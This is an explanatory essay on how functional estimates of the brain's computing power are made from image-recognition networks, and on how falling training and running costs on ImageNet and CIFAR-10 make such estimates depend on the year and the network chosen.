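# How algorithmic progress lowers functional estimates of the brain's computing power

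## What a functional estimate of brain compute is and how one is made

A functional estimate of brain compute is an estimate of how much computing power would be enough to do what a human brain does. To make one, a researcher picks a machine that already matches part of the brain at some task, works out how much computing power the machine uses, and scales that figure up to the whole brain. For example, if a program names the objects in photographs about as well as a person does, and people use a hundredth of the brain for that task, then a first guess for the whole brain is a hundred times the program's computing power.

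The main alternative to a functional estimate is a synapse-based one, which starts from counts of neurons, the synapses that connect them and the electrical spikes that pass between them, and multiplies by the arithmetic a computer would need to model each event. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses both approaches, along with two others based on the brain's energy budget and its internal communication. Its synapse-based range is 1e13 (a 1 followed by thirteen zeros) to 1e17 operations per second. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the report (now called Coefficient Giving), wanted the answer to help forecast when AI systems will be able to do what people do.

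A functional estimate is attractive because the estimator can check whether a machine does a task without settling which details of a neuron matter. But the estimator also has to say how much of the brain the machine stands in for, which is very hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early functional estimate from the retina. For image-recognition software, the natural comparison is the visual cortex, the region that receives signals from the retina and begins to process them.

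### FLOP, training cost and running cost

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer performs per second. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs around 4e17.

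A FLOP count leaves out memory and the time it takes to move data. Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate, so a FLOP/s figure alone can't tell us which actual computer would do the job. Actual speed can differ greatly from what a FLOP count suggests. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) compares two image-recognition networks on the same graphics processor. EfficientNet-B0 needs about a tenth as many FLOP per image as ResNet-50 (0.39 billion against 4.1 billion), but it was slightly slower, processing 510 images per second against 536.

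The compute needed to train a neural network is easy to confuse with the compute needed to run it. The developer trains a network once, setting its millions of adjustable numbers by running it on a great many examples. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Running compute is the FLOP the finished network uses on a single input, such as one image. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify an image, but its training took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times more.

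A functional estimate uses the compute needed to run a model, because it measures what is needed to perform the brain's tasks, not to learn them. Researchers have also measured how much the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen over the years, but that figure cannot be used directly in the estimate.

### ImageNet and the human score

We can say that a network "matches" people at recognising objects only if both have taken the same test. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs that people have sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, an annual competition used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how entrants trained their systems on the labelled images, then submitted guesses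 for a separate set whose labels the organisers withheld.

The two common scores are top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's first guess is the correct label, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is used because each photograph has only one official label but may well show several things. If a picture of a dog on a sofa is labelled "dog", a network that answers "sofa" hasn't really made a mistake.

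According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won. It then fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong in the set of images that researchers use to report scores, and that a third of those images have more than one valid label. Correcting the labels raised the top-1 accuracy of ordinary image classifiers by at most 1.2 percentage points. Still, a difference of a point between two networks, or between a network and a person, may not mean much.

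The human score that is usually used comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built an interface that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and let the user pick five. Their first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, which won in 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%.

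"Human level" on ImageNet, usually given as about 95% top-5 accuracy, is the score of a single well-trained volunteer. The threshold depends on who is chosen as the reference. If it had been the second annotator, the winning network of 2013, with an error of 11.7%, would already have counted as human-level. On the 204 images that both people labelled, counting an image as correct if either person got it right lowers the error to 2.4%. By that standard, GoogLeNet would have been well below human level.

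The type of mistake matters too. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not considering the right category, which Russakovsky and colleagues found to be the most common failing in untrained people. These errors come more from trouble remembering a long list of categories, including many breeds of dog, than from trouble seeing. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result to beat the 5.1% figure, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

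### The recipe as a formula

With those terms in hand, the estimate is one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{whole-brain FLOP/s} = \frac{\text{running cost per image} \times \text{images per second} \times \text{correction factor}}{\text{brain share}}$$

The number of FLOP used per image is a property of the network. Multiplying it by the number of images a person can recognise per second gives the FLOP/s of a network that works at human speed. The brain share, which depends only on the brain, is the fraction of the brain's capacity that does the same task as the network. The correction factor depends on both the network and human ability. It is the multiple by which the network's compute would have to rise before it could do everything people can do at this task, including what the benchmark doesn't test.

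The estimate depends most on the step of dividing by the brain share. This step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per neuron as the part the network matches. It also assumes that the amount of neural activity a brain devotes to a task indicates how much arithmetic the task needs, which is plainly false for some tasks. Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which are up to ten digits long. A person doing this mentally uses a great deal of neural activity, while a computer uses one FLOP. Applied to mental multiplication, the formula gives a fraction of one FLOP/s for the whole brain.

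Carlsmith replies that evolution did not shape the brain to multiply large numbers or play chess, but would have strongly favored brains that were good at spotting food and predators. Object recognition is therefore a fairer test than most tasks, though this doesn't show that the brain does it efficiently.

The same method can be used for tasks other than vision. Carlsmith lists three earlier estimates of this form, without vetting them. Eric Drexler compared a speech recogniser that runs on 1e9 FLOP/s with 0.1% of the brain, which gives 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and a translation system that runs on 1e11 FLOP/s with 1% of the brain, which gives 1e13. Ray Kurzweil compared a program for locating sounds, which runs at 1e11 calculations per second, with 0.1% of the brain, which gives 1e14. Each estimate is just the system's compute divided by the fraction of the brain, so the correction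 factor is in effect 1.

### Carlsmith's visual-cortex estimate

For the machine, Carlsmith chose EfficientNet-B2, one of eight networks that Tan and Le (2019) designed in *EfficientNet* to get as much accuracy as possible out of each FLOP. They first found a small network through an automated search that rewarded accuracy and penalised FLOP. They then enlarged it in steps, each of which made the network about 1.2 times deeper and 1.1 times wider, made its input image 1.15 times larger on each side, and roughly doubled the FLOP needed to run it. Earlier designers had mostly increased one of these dimensions at a time, and Tan and Le found that accuracy then levelled off sooner.

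EfficientNet-B2 reaches 80.1% top-1 and 94.9% top-5 accuracy using 1.0 billion FLOP per image. The first annotator's top-5 accuracy was also 94.9%.

*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) puts the compute needed to run the same network at 2.0 billion FLOP, and its figures for EfficientNet-B0 and B1 are also exactly double those of Tan and Le. This is likely because running a network consists largely of multiplications, each followed by an addition, and some people count the pair as one operation while others count it as two. A factor of two hardly matters in an estimate this rough, but it would matter to someone comparing two networks from tables that follow different conventions.

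Carlsmith took the speed from the neuroscientist Won Mok Shim, who reported a fair amount of agreement in the field that people can recognise about ten images per second. At 1e9 FLOP per image, that is 1e10 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of what a V100 can do.

The calculation combines the accuracy of slow, deliberate labelling with the speed of a quick glance, a mismatch that Carlsmith mentions only in passing. The annotators whose accuracy defines human level labelled about one image per minute, and some images took them several minutes. Nobody scores 95% on ImageNet at ten images per second, so combining the two figures pushes the estimate up. But the annotators spent a good part of each minute searching a list of 1,000 categories, so the speed of the visual part of the task is surely much closer to that of a glance.

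The next step is to estimate the brain share, which requires comparing such a network with the visual cortex. The best reason for the comparison is that networks trained to classify images are among the best available predictors of what neurons there do. Carlsmith cites a study of monkeys in which features from such a network accounted for 51.6% of the explainable variation in spiking in V1, the primary visual cortex, which handles the early stages of visual processing. Other work found similar figures for later stages. Units in the first layers of these networks also respond to edges at particular angles, much as V1 neurons do. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, was less impressed, and pointed out that a trivial observation about a computer can account for half the variation in the activity of its transistors.

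Carlsmith measures the region's size by its number of neurons. A 1995 estimate puts human V1 at about 3e8 neurons, but newer counts in chimpanzees suggest this could be too low by up to a factor of ten. Carlsmith therefore uses 3e8 to 3e9, or 0.3% to 3% of the brain's roughly 1e11 neurons. He found no good count for the visual cortex as a whole and settled on 1e9 to 1e10, or 1% to 10%. He thinks the top of that range looks high, since it would be more than half of the neurons in the cortex.

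Only some of that tissue can be doing anything like image classification. In the monkey recordings, the image explained a meaningful part of the activity in about half of the V1 neurons, about 28% on average, and image classifiers could account for about half of that. Multiplying these three figures gives a loose estimate of 7%. Carlsmith uses a cautious value of 1% of V1, a middle value of 1% of the whole visual cortex, and a generous value of 10% of the visual cortex.

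The correction factors are 10, 100 and 1,000. The factor of 10 roughly reflects the finer input from the eye, and the factor of 100 roughly reflects the computation needed by a much larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the factor of 1,000.

| Case | What the network stands in for | Brain share | Correction factor | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
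|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1%–1% | 10 | 1e13–1e14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01%–0.1% | 100 | 1e15–1e16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003%–0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16–3e17 |

In the middle row, multiplying 1e10 FLOP/s by 100 gives 1e12 FLOP/s. Dividing that by 0.1% gives 1e15 FLOP/s, and dividing it by 0.01% gives 1e16 FLOP/s. A smaller brain share gives a larger estimate because the same network then represents less of the brain.

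The top of the high case is about 30,000 times the bottom of the low case. The correction factor contributes a factor of 100 and the brain share a factor of about 300. The table doesn't show the effect of basing the brain share on neuron counts. The cortex accounts for a larger part of the brain's volume, energy use and probably synapses than of its neurons, so a share based on any of these would probably be larger and the estimate lower.

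### How much weight Carlsmith gives it

In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith calls the values for the brain share and the correction factor "very made-up" and says he holds the resulting functional estimates "very lightly". He trusts these estimates less than the synapse-based range, which he doesn't consider firm either.

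Part of the difficulty is that the visual cortex does more than classify images. In mice, the same V1 neurons represent both what the animal sees and how it is moving, and their response to an identical image changes with where the animal thinks it is in a virtual maze. Several of the experts Carlsmith spoke to thought the idea that each brain region has one job was out of date.

If that is right, there may be no true value for the brain share to approximate. Carlsmith asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that even "at least a millionth" means anything as an answer, though it sounds like a safe lower limit. "At least 1% of V1" could have the same problem.

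The correction factor is uncertain because nobody knows how much bigger a network would have to be to handle odd or altered images as well as people do. Carlsmith considers how high this factor could go an especially important question. A value well above 1,000 would raise even the high-case estimate.

Carlsmith does use the exercise as a rough consistency check. Suppose the job that EfficientNet-B2 does corresponds to about 1% of V1. To get a whole-brain figure well above 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of the synapse-based range, one would have to believe that the network uses only about 0.1% of the FLOP/s needed to do that job to a fully human standard. He counts this as weak evidence that the synapse-based range is not far too low. That seems about right, though it depends on the 1% figure, which the wheelbarrow example puts in doubt.

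Overall, he thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. He bases these judgements mostly on the other methods, and they are about how much compute would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum.

### The term that depends on the date

The formula's figure for the compute needed to run a network depends on which network one chooses, even though it seems more solid than the two guesses because anyone can count a published network's operations.

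The forum post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* applies the same method to CoAtNet-7, a state-of-the-art network that uses 2.6e12 FLOP per image. It compares the network with the whole of V1, counted as 0.3% of the brain's neurons, and gets 8e15 FLOP/s with no correction factor. (The post's author ended up doubting the premise, because V1 does much more than recognise still pictures.) The same calculation with EfficientNet-B2 gives about 3e12 FLOP/s, which is lower by a factor of 2,600. This gap is weak evidence of better or worse methods, because a network built for the highest possible score uses much of its arithmetic on accuracy beyond the human reference. A fair comparison requires networks with the same score.

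Tan and Le's own comparisons come close to that. They list ResNet-152, from 2016, at 93.8% top-5 accuracy and 11 billion FLOP per image, which is eleven times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2 for slightly lower accuracy. Inception-v3, from the same year, reached 94.4% with 5.7 billion FLOP.

If Carlsmith had done his calculation in 2016 with ResNet-152 and the same assumptions about the brain, his middle case would have been about 1e16 to 1e17 FLOP/s instead of 1e15 to 1e16. With Inception-v3, it would have been nearly six times the published figure. The guesses about brain share and correction factor are the same in both calculations, so they cancel out of the comparison, however bad they are. The difference comes from the work engineers did on image recognition between 2016 and 2019. A functional estimate therefore always depends on when it was made, and anyone who quotes one should give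 the year and the network.

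## Measuring the fall in training cost at a fixed accuracy

Researchers have measured progress in image recognition mostly by the compute needed to train a network. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose training compute because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the compute needed to use them. Although a functional estimate depends on the compute needed to run a network, their results are the best-documented case of methods improving on a fixed task, and anyone measuring the fall in running compute will face many of the same difficulties.

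Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image recognition by fixing a score and counting the FLOP that successive networks needed to reach it. They applied an idea from older problems, such as sorting a list, where computer scientists compare programs by how much work each needs to finish the same job. Progress on ImageNet is usually measured by higher scores, but these may come from better methods, more compute or more data. Points of accuracy are also hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown remark that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%.

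### Retraining networks to AlexNet's score

Hernandez and Brown set the fixed score by training a copy of AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. The copy reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, compared with the 83.0% reported in the original paper. They then trained fourteen later networks from scratch, using public code and mostly its suggested settings, and noted when each one first matched the copy.

Training goes through the same images many times, and one pass through all of them is an epoch. The compute used up to a given epoch is

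$$\text{training compute} = 3 \times \text{FLOP per image} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs}$$

The factor of 3 covers both steps of training on an image. The computer first classifies the image, then works backwards through the network to find how every adjustable number should change. The second step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first.

AlexNet uses 0.77 billion FLOP per image, and the copy trained for 90 epochs of 1.28 million images each, so the formula gives 2.7e17 FLOP. EfficientNet-B0, a smaller relative of the network Carlsmith used, uses 0.39 billion FLOP per image and reached AlexNet's score after 4 epochs. Its total is 6.0e15 FLOP, or 44 times less.

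| Network | Year | Compute to reach 79.1% top-5 (1e15 FLOP) | Reduction from AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 266 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 368 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 61 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 119 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 12.9 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 6.0 | 44 |

These totals match the paper's formula, with the factor of 3 included, only if they are read as multiples of 1e15 FLOP. They are published with the label "teraflop/s-days", which is a much larger unit. The ratios between the totals are the same in either unit.

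Some advances in accuracy did not reduce the compute needed for training. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet, but it used more compute to reach each level of accuracy along the way. ResNet-50 needed about twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to match AlexNet's accuracy, although it eventually reached a much higher accuracy. The 44-fold figure compares AlexNet with the 2019 network that needed the least compute to match it. The fall would be smaller for a typical network of that time.

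A 44-fold fall in training compute over seven years is about five and a half halvings, or one roughly every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months. For comparison, they estimate hardware improvement using Moore's law, the rule that computer chips double in density about every two years. This gives an 11-fold gain over the same period. The two gains multiply, so if hardware kept to that pace, training a network to AlexNet's level became nearly 500 times cheaper.

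AlexNet's score is far below the roughly 95% that counts as human level. Hernandez and Brown also looked at a harder target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. Around four years later, EfficientNet-B1 reached it after 71 epochs with about a tenth of ResNet-50's compute. They put the halving time at 17 months and were surprised that it was so close to the figure for AlexNet. This comparison is more useful for a brain estimate because the target is nearer to human accuracy. However, they describe it as a shallow check, and it uses only one pair of networks.

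They counted FLOP rather than money because prices reflect several kinds of progress. In DAWNBench, a training contest run by Stanford, entrants cut the cost of training a model to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Better training methods contributed to this 184-fold fall, but so did newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and software that used more of each chip's capacity.

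### Why later networks need less training

Some of the saving came from networks that learn in fewer epochs and some from networks that use less arithmetic per image. Hernandez and Brown credit five developments, based partly on their own tests and partly on results reported by each network's designers.

Batch normalization mainly reduces the number of epochs. During training, each layer keeps changing, which shifts the size and spread of the numbers it passes to the next. Batch normalization rescales these numbers using their average and spread over the group of images being processed. Training can then change the network in larger steps without becoming unstable. Its inventors used it to match the earlier Inception network with 14 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, and the network didn't learn at all.

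Residual connections make it easier to train networks with many layers. Each connection adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output, so those layers only have to learn a correction to the input. The error signal can also travel back along these connections, so it reaches the early layers without fading. ResNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet all use residual connections. Hernandez and Brown don't separately estimate how much training computation they save.

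Sparsity here means leaving out connections. In an ordinary layer, every output uses every channel of the input, where a channel is a map of where some feature appears in the image. A sparse layer uses only some of these combinations, so it does less arithmetic per image. ShuffleNet, for example, divides the channels into groups, computes within each group, and then mixes the groups so that information spreads between them. The designers of GoogLeNet named sparsity as their main inspiration, and their network needed 4.3 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy.

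Network size also matters, because a network built for a high score does unnecessary arithmetic when the target is low. Hernandez and Brown made ResNet-50 shallower and narrower, and gave it smaller images, following the rule that Tan and Le used to enlarge EfficientNet. The reduced network reached AlexNet's score with 2.1 times less compute. This change required no new invention, so part of the measured progress comes from matching the network's size to the target score.

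The last cause is architecture search, the automated trial of many designs, which produced EfficientNet-B0. This network needed 1.8 times less training compute than the best ShuffleNet. The total for EfficientNet-B0 covers only the final training run. Leaving out the search is reasonable if many people use the design, but it understates the compute needed to develop it.

Hernandez and Brown suggest, as a rough estimate, that sparsity could account for a factor of at least 4.3 in the 25-fold gain up to ShuffleNet v2, which leaves a factor of 5.8 for batch normalization and residual connections together. A further factor of 1.8 from architecture search brings the total to 44. Measuring each share would require removing the features one at a time from networks of equal size, which they didn't do, and they warn that the gains may combine in unpredictable ways.

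### How the procedure affects the result

After 62 of its 90 training epochs, AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy, only 0.3 points below its final score. If its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold fall in training compute instead of a 44-fold one. The baseline therefore depends on how long the designers chose to train the model.

The learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each group of images, had an even bigger effect. Researchers usually kept the rate constant for 30 epochs and then cut it to a tenth. Accuracy jumps at each cut, and many of the networks passed AlexNet's score at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet. This often reduced the measured compute by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. At one halving every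 16 months, that reduction equals 16 to 32 months of progress.

Lowering the learning rate gradually is also an improvement in method, so counting it isn't wrong. But AlexNet kept its original schedule, so the comparison doesn't show how much less compute the 2012 network would have needed with a 2019 schedule.

The 44-fold fall for EfficientNet-B0 is also sensitive to small changes in the length of training. The network needed only 4 epochs, and one more would have reduced the fall to 35-fold. Hernandez and Brown didn't train this network themselves. They got the number of epochs from its designers, who shortened the warm-up for the purpose. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, normally takes 5 epochs.

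Other choices make the fall look too small. Later designers tuned their networks for the highest final score, not for reaching AlexNet's accuracy, so more tuning for that target could only have lowered the later totals. The copy of AlexNet also probably started from better initial values than the original. And the method can't measure savings made before some network reached the target, so it misses whatever AlexNet itself saved compared with earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown think this first saving, perhaps 100-fold or more, may often be larger than all the later ones together, but they haven't measured it.

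These effects can't be combined into a proper margin of error. A fair reading of the evidence is that the computing needed to train a model to AlexNet's accuracy fell by between 20 and 100 times, and the exact figure of 44 deserves little weight.

### Fitting a formula to published networks

Retraining is slow and covers only the networks that someone chooses to retrain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead. They recorded the year, top-1 accuracy, number of training images and estimated training compute for 124 networks tested on ImageNet. When a paper didn't state the compute, they estimated it from the network's design and length of training, or from the chips used and the hours they ran.

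They left out later copies of older networks, because a copy may benefit from better software than the original had. They also left out networks found by architecture search, which excludes EfficientNet-B0, the most efficient network of 2019 and one that the other study included.

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that accuracy depends on two things, compute and data, and that a shortage of either one holds the network back:

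$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad C = a + b\,(\text{year} - 2012) + c\,\ln(\text{training compute})$$

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *D* has the same form as *C*, with the number of training images in place of compute. Because the two values are multiplied, accuracy can never be higher than the smaller of them. A network with enormous compute but few images is limited by its data, and vice versa.

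*C* rises by *b* each year, even if compute stays the same, and by *c* ln 2 each time compute doubles. The halving time is the time in which better methods contribute as much as one doubling of compute, which is *c* ln 2 / *b* years. The fitted values are 0.159 for *b* and 0.154 for *c*, which gives a halving time of about eight months. To estimate the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of their data. The average halving time was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

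That interval covers very different rates of progress. Over seven years, the compute required falls about 10-fold if it halves every 25 months, about 650-fold if it halves every 9 months, and about two million-fold if it halves every 4 months. The 16-month figure from Hernandez and Brown falls well inside the interval, so the fit is too imprecise to show whether the two studies' estimates differ.

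Erdil and Besiroglu point out other weaknesses in the fit. Most of the 124 networks date from the later years. Very different constants fit the data almost equally well, so they had to steer the fit away from unrealistic values. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, so the result is an average and doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

### How much came from algorithms, compute and data

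We can use the same formula to divide the credit for the improvement in accuracy from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a much larger network that used later methods, more compute and more images. We start with AlexNet's values, change these three factors one at a time, and see how much the predicted accuracy rises with each change. The results depend on the order, because extra compute helps less once better methods have already raised the accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore averaged the results over all six possible orders, a technique from game theory known as the Shapley value.

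From AlexNet to ResNet-50, better algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, algorithms and compute account for about 44% each, and data for the remaining 12%. From ResNeXt-101, a successor of ResNet, to the later network BiT-L, algorithms contributed only 25%, the lowest share for any pair. Over time, improvement came less from new methods and more from greater scale.

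These percentages are shares of a rise in accuracy, so they don't translate directly into savings in FLOP. They do help show whether newer methods make better use of compute or of data, which matters for a functional estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu found that better use of compute explained between 4 and 11 times more of the gain in accuracy than better use of data did. Needing fewer training images wouldn't help someone estimate the compute needed to run a network, so most of the progress was of the type more relevant to a functional estimate.

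### How the threshold changes the halving time

Erdil and Besiroglu object to the idea of picking one score and treating the result as the general rate of progress. If the score is easy, an old network with a bit more compute can reach it as well, and the new methods don't seem to have achieved much. If the score is hard, the old network might not get there with any amount of compute, and the new methods seem to have achieved everything. They used their fitted formula to show how much this matters:

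| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time (months) | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

The choice of threshold makes little difference between 60% and 80%. The rate of progress in the last row is absurd, and it results from the formula's limit on accuracy, σ(*D*). With the 1.28 million images that AlexNet used, the fitted limit for 2012 is about 0.86, so according to the formula no amount of compute could have reached 88% that year with those images. When the limit later rises past the target, the compute required falls from infinite to finite, and any halving time calculated near that point will be tiny.

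The halving time is still fairly stable at EfficientNet-B2's accuracy of 80.1%, the level relevant to Carlsmith's estimate, which uses that network. Setting a much higher standard for human performance could move the target into the range where the method no longer works.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because they used a low accuracy threshold. The table doesn't support this. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and near that level the fitted formula still gives a halving time of less than 8 months, about half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. At that rate, the compute needed for training would fall by a factor of about 1,900 over seven years, compared with the factor of 44 that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining models.

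A fall of 1,900 times from AlexNet's 2.7e17 FLOP leaves 1.4e14. That is enough for a single pass through the training images by a network with less than a tenth of EfficientNet-B0's arithmetic per image, which is far less compute than anything Hernandez and Brown tested. Their result is more believable at this level of accuracy because it comes from training runs, whereas the fit has to infer how little compute a modest network would have needed from papers that mostly report attempts to set accuracy records.

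The gap between the studies probably has more to do with the choice of networks and the small amount of data than with software, the other reason that Erdil and Besiroglu offer. Hernandez and Brown trained even their old networks with modern libraries, which may hide some of the progress. But a faster library mostly lets a chip do the same arithmetic in less time. That doesn't change a FLOP count based on the network's design, although it could affect the totals that Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from hours of chip time.

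Some methods help only at a certain scale. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who added modern techniques to a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. With the same compute and data, it made fewer than half as many errors. But when he replaced it with a small vision transformer, a modern design that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, it performed poorly with that amount of compute. The fall in compute therefore depends on the size of the networks as well as the date, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that it depends strongly on scale in language models.

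### ImageNet training in 2025 and 2026

Both measurements are several years old, but people still use them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) quotes the 44-fold fall, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the nine-month halving time for computer vision. One reason may be that engineers have turned to other tasks. In June 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA listed its fastest times in MLPerf Training 6.0, an industry contest for training speed. The seven tasks on the list cover language models, image generation and recommendations, and none is ImageNet classification.

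Researchers still use ImageNet to compare training algorithms, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes to its adjustable numbers. The most careful comparison is the AlgoPerf benchmark, which fixes the network, the chips and the target score and lets entrants change little besides the training algorithm. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of AlgoPerf's first competition. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the winning entry needed 43% of the allowed time and a well-tuned standard algorithm needed 91%, so the winner was about twice as fast. With ResNet-50, only one entry reached the target reliably, and it used 97% of the allowed time.

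The next round was stricter because each algorithm had to use the same settings for all nine tasks. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* that none of the 13 entries reached the ResNet-50 target of about 77.4% top-1 accuracy. They also checked what would happen if every target were 10% easier, which lowers the required accuracy for ResNet-50 to about 69.7%. One entry's time for the vision transformer fell from 88% of the limit to 27%, and the same entry now passed on ResNet-50 in 11% of the time allowed. At Hernandez and Brown's rate of progress, better methods would take more than two years to match the saving on the vision transformer.

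Smaller studies report smaller gains. *NysAct* (2025) used a new training algorithm to bring a vision transformer to 68% top-1 accuracy in 119 epochs, compared with 144 for the standard method. *Pseudo-Asynchronous Local SGD* (2025) used another algorithm to train ResNet-50 to 75% accuracy with an 18.4% speedup in training steps. These figures don't measure savings in FLOP, because a step or an epoch may involve more arithmetic under a new algorithm.

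Training time is an imperfect measure because it depends on the chips and on how well the programmer used them. *Temperon* (2026), which uses other image collections, therefore calculates training time by multiplying the number of epochs needed to reach a target by the time per epoch, measured separately on an idle processor. It also reruns every competing method on the same system instead of copying times from other papers.

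The gains of 20% and a factor of two don't show that progress on ImageNet has slowed, because AlgoPerf deliberately keeps the network fixed. Hernandez and Brown let everything change, including the network, and most of the causes they name are changes to the network. Someone would have to repeat their retraining with current networks to find out how much the computation needed to reach AlexNet's or ResNet-50's score has fallen since 2019.

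No one knows how much further the training compute could fall. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, considers a vision transformer that scored 89% top-1 after 4e21 FLOP of training. It roughly estimates, based on the number of categories and the complexity of the images, that the same result might be possible with about ten billion times less compute, or 4e11 FLOP. EfficientNet-B2 uses that much to classify 400 photographs. For AI software in general, *GATE*'s range for the maximum possible gain is 50-fold to a hundred million-fold.

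### Speed records on CIFAR-10

The record is more continuous for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten categories. Enthusiasts compete to train a network to 94% accuracy in the shortest time, usually on a single A100 graphics processor. The DAWNBench contest used the same target, which happens to be the human accuracy that Karpathy reported in 2011.

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) reports that a method from 2019 would have taken about 10.4 seconds on this chip, and that the record in 2023 was 6.3 seconds. Jordan lowered the record to 3.29 seconds, using 3.6e14 FLOP. A later version, in the software collection *cifar10 airbench*, takes 2.59 seconds and 2.9e14 FLOP. The company Hiverge then reached 1.98 seconds. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, cut this to 1.83 seconds in an experiment by the research group Fulcrum.

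From 2019 to 2026 the time fell by a factor of 5.7, halving in nearly three years on average. This is much slower than the fall on ImageNet between 2012 and 2019, but the 2019 CIFAR-10 method already came out of a speed contest, while AlexNet was a first attempt. Earlier progress on CIFAR-10 looks more like the progress on ImageNet after AlexNet. The best CIFAR-10 method of 2011 used 26 times as much compute as Jordan's and reached only 80.5% accuracy.

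Jordan's account shows where such savings come from. A sensible standard method took 45 epochs. Setting the first layer from the statistics of small patches of the training images, instead of having the network learn it, reduced this to 21. Starting the other layers so that they passed on their input largely unchanged reduced it to 18, and two changes to how the network updates its numbers reduced it to 12. Training programs usually choose at random whether to mirror each picture, so the network often sees the same version twice in a row. Jordan alternated the two versions instead, which saved about one epoch and also sped up some ImageNet training.

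Most of these tricks saved about the same number of epochs whether he measured the saving by adding them to a slow method or by removing them from the final one, so the savings added up rather than multiplied. This is a reason to be cautious about the rough division of the 44-fold gain into factors of 4.3, 5.8 and 1.8, although CIFAR-10 is a much smaller problem.

Here too, the compute required rises steeply with the target accuracy. Jordan's methods need 3.6e14 FLOP for 94%, 1.4e15 for 95% and 7.2e15 for 96%, so reaching 96% takes 20 times as much compute as reaching 94%. The later version reaches 96% with 3.1e15 FLOP. Ordinary training of ResNet-18, a common choice in research, takes 3.2e16 FLOP to do the same. Many researchers were evidently still using ten times as much compute as the best public method required, so a measurement based on typical practice would miss most of the progress.

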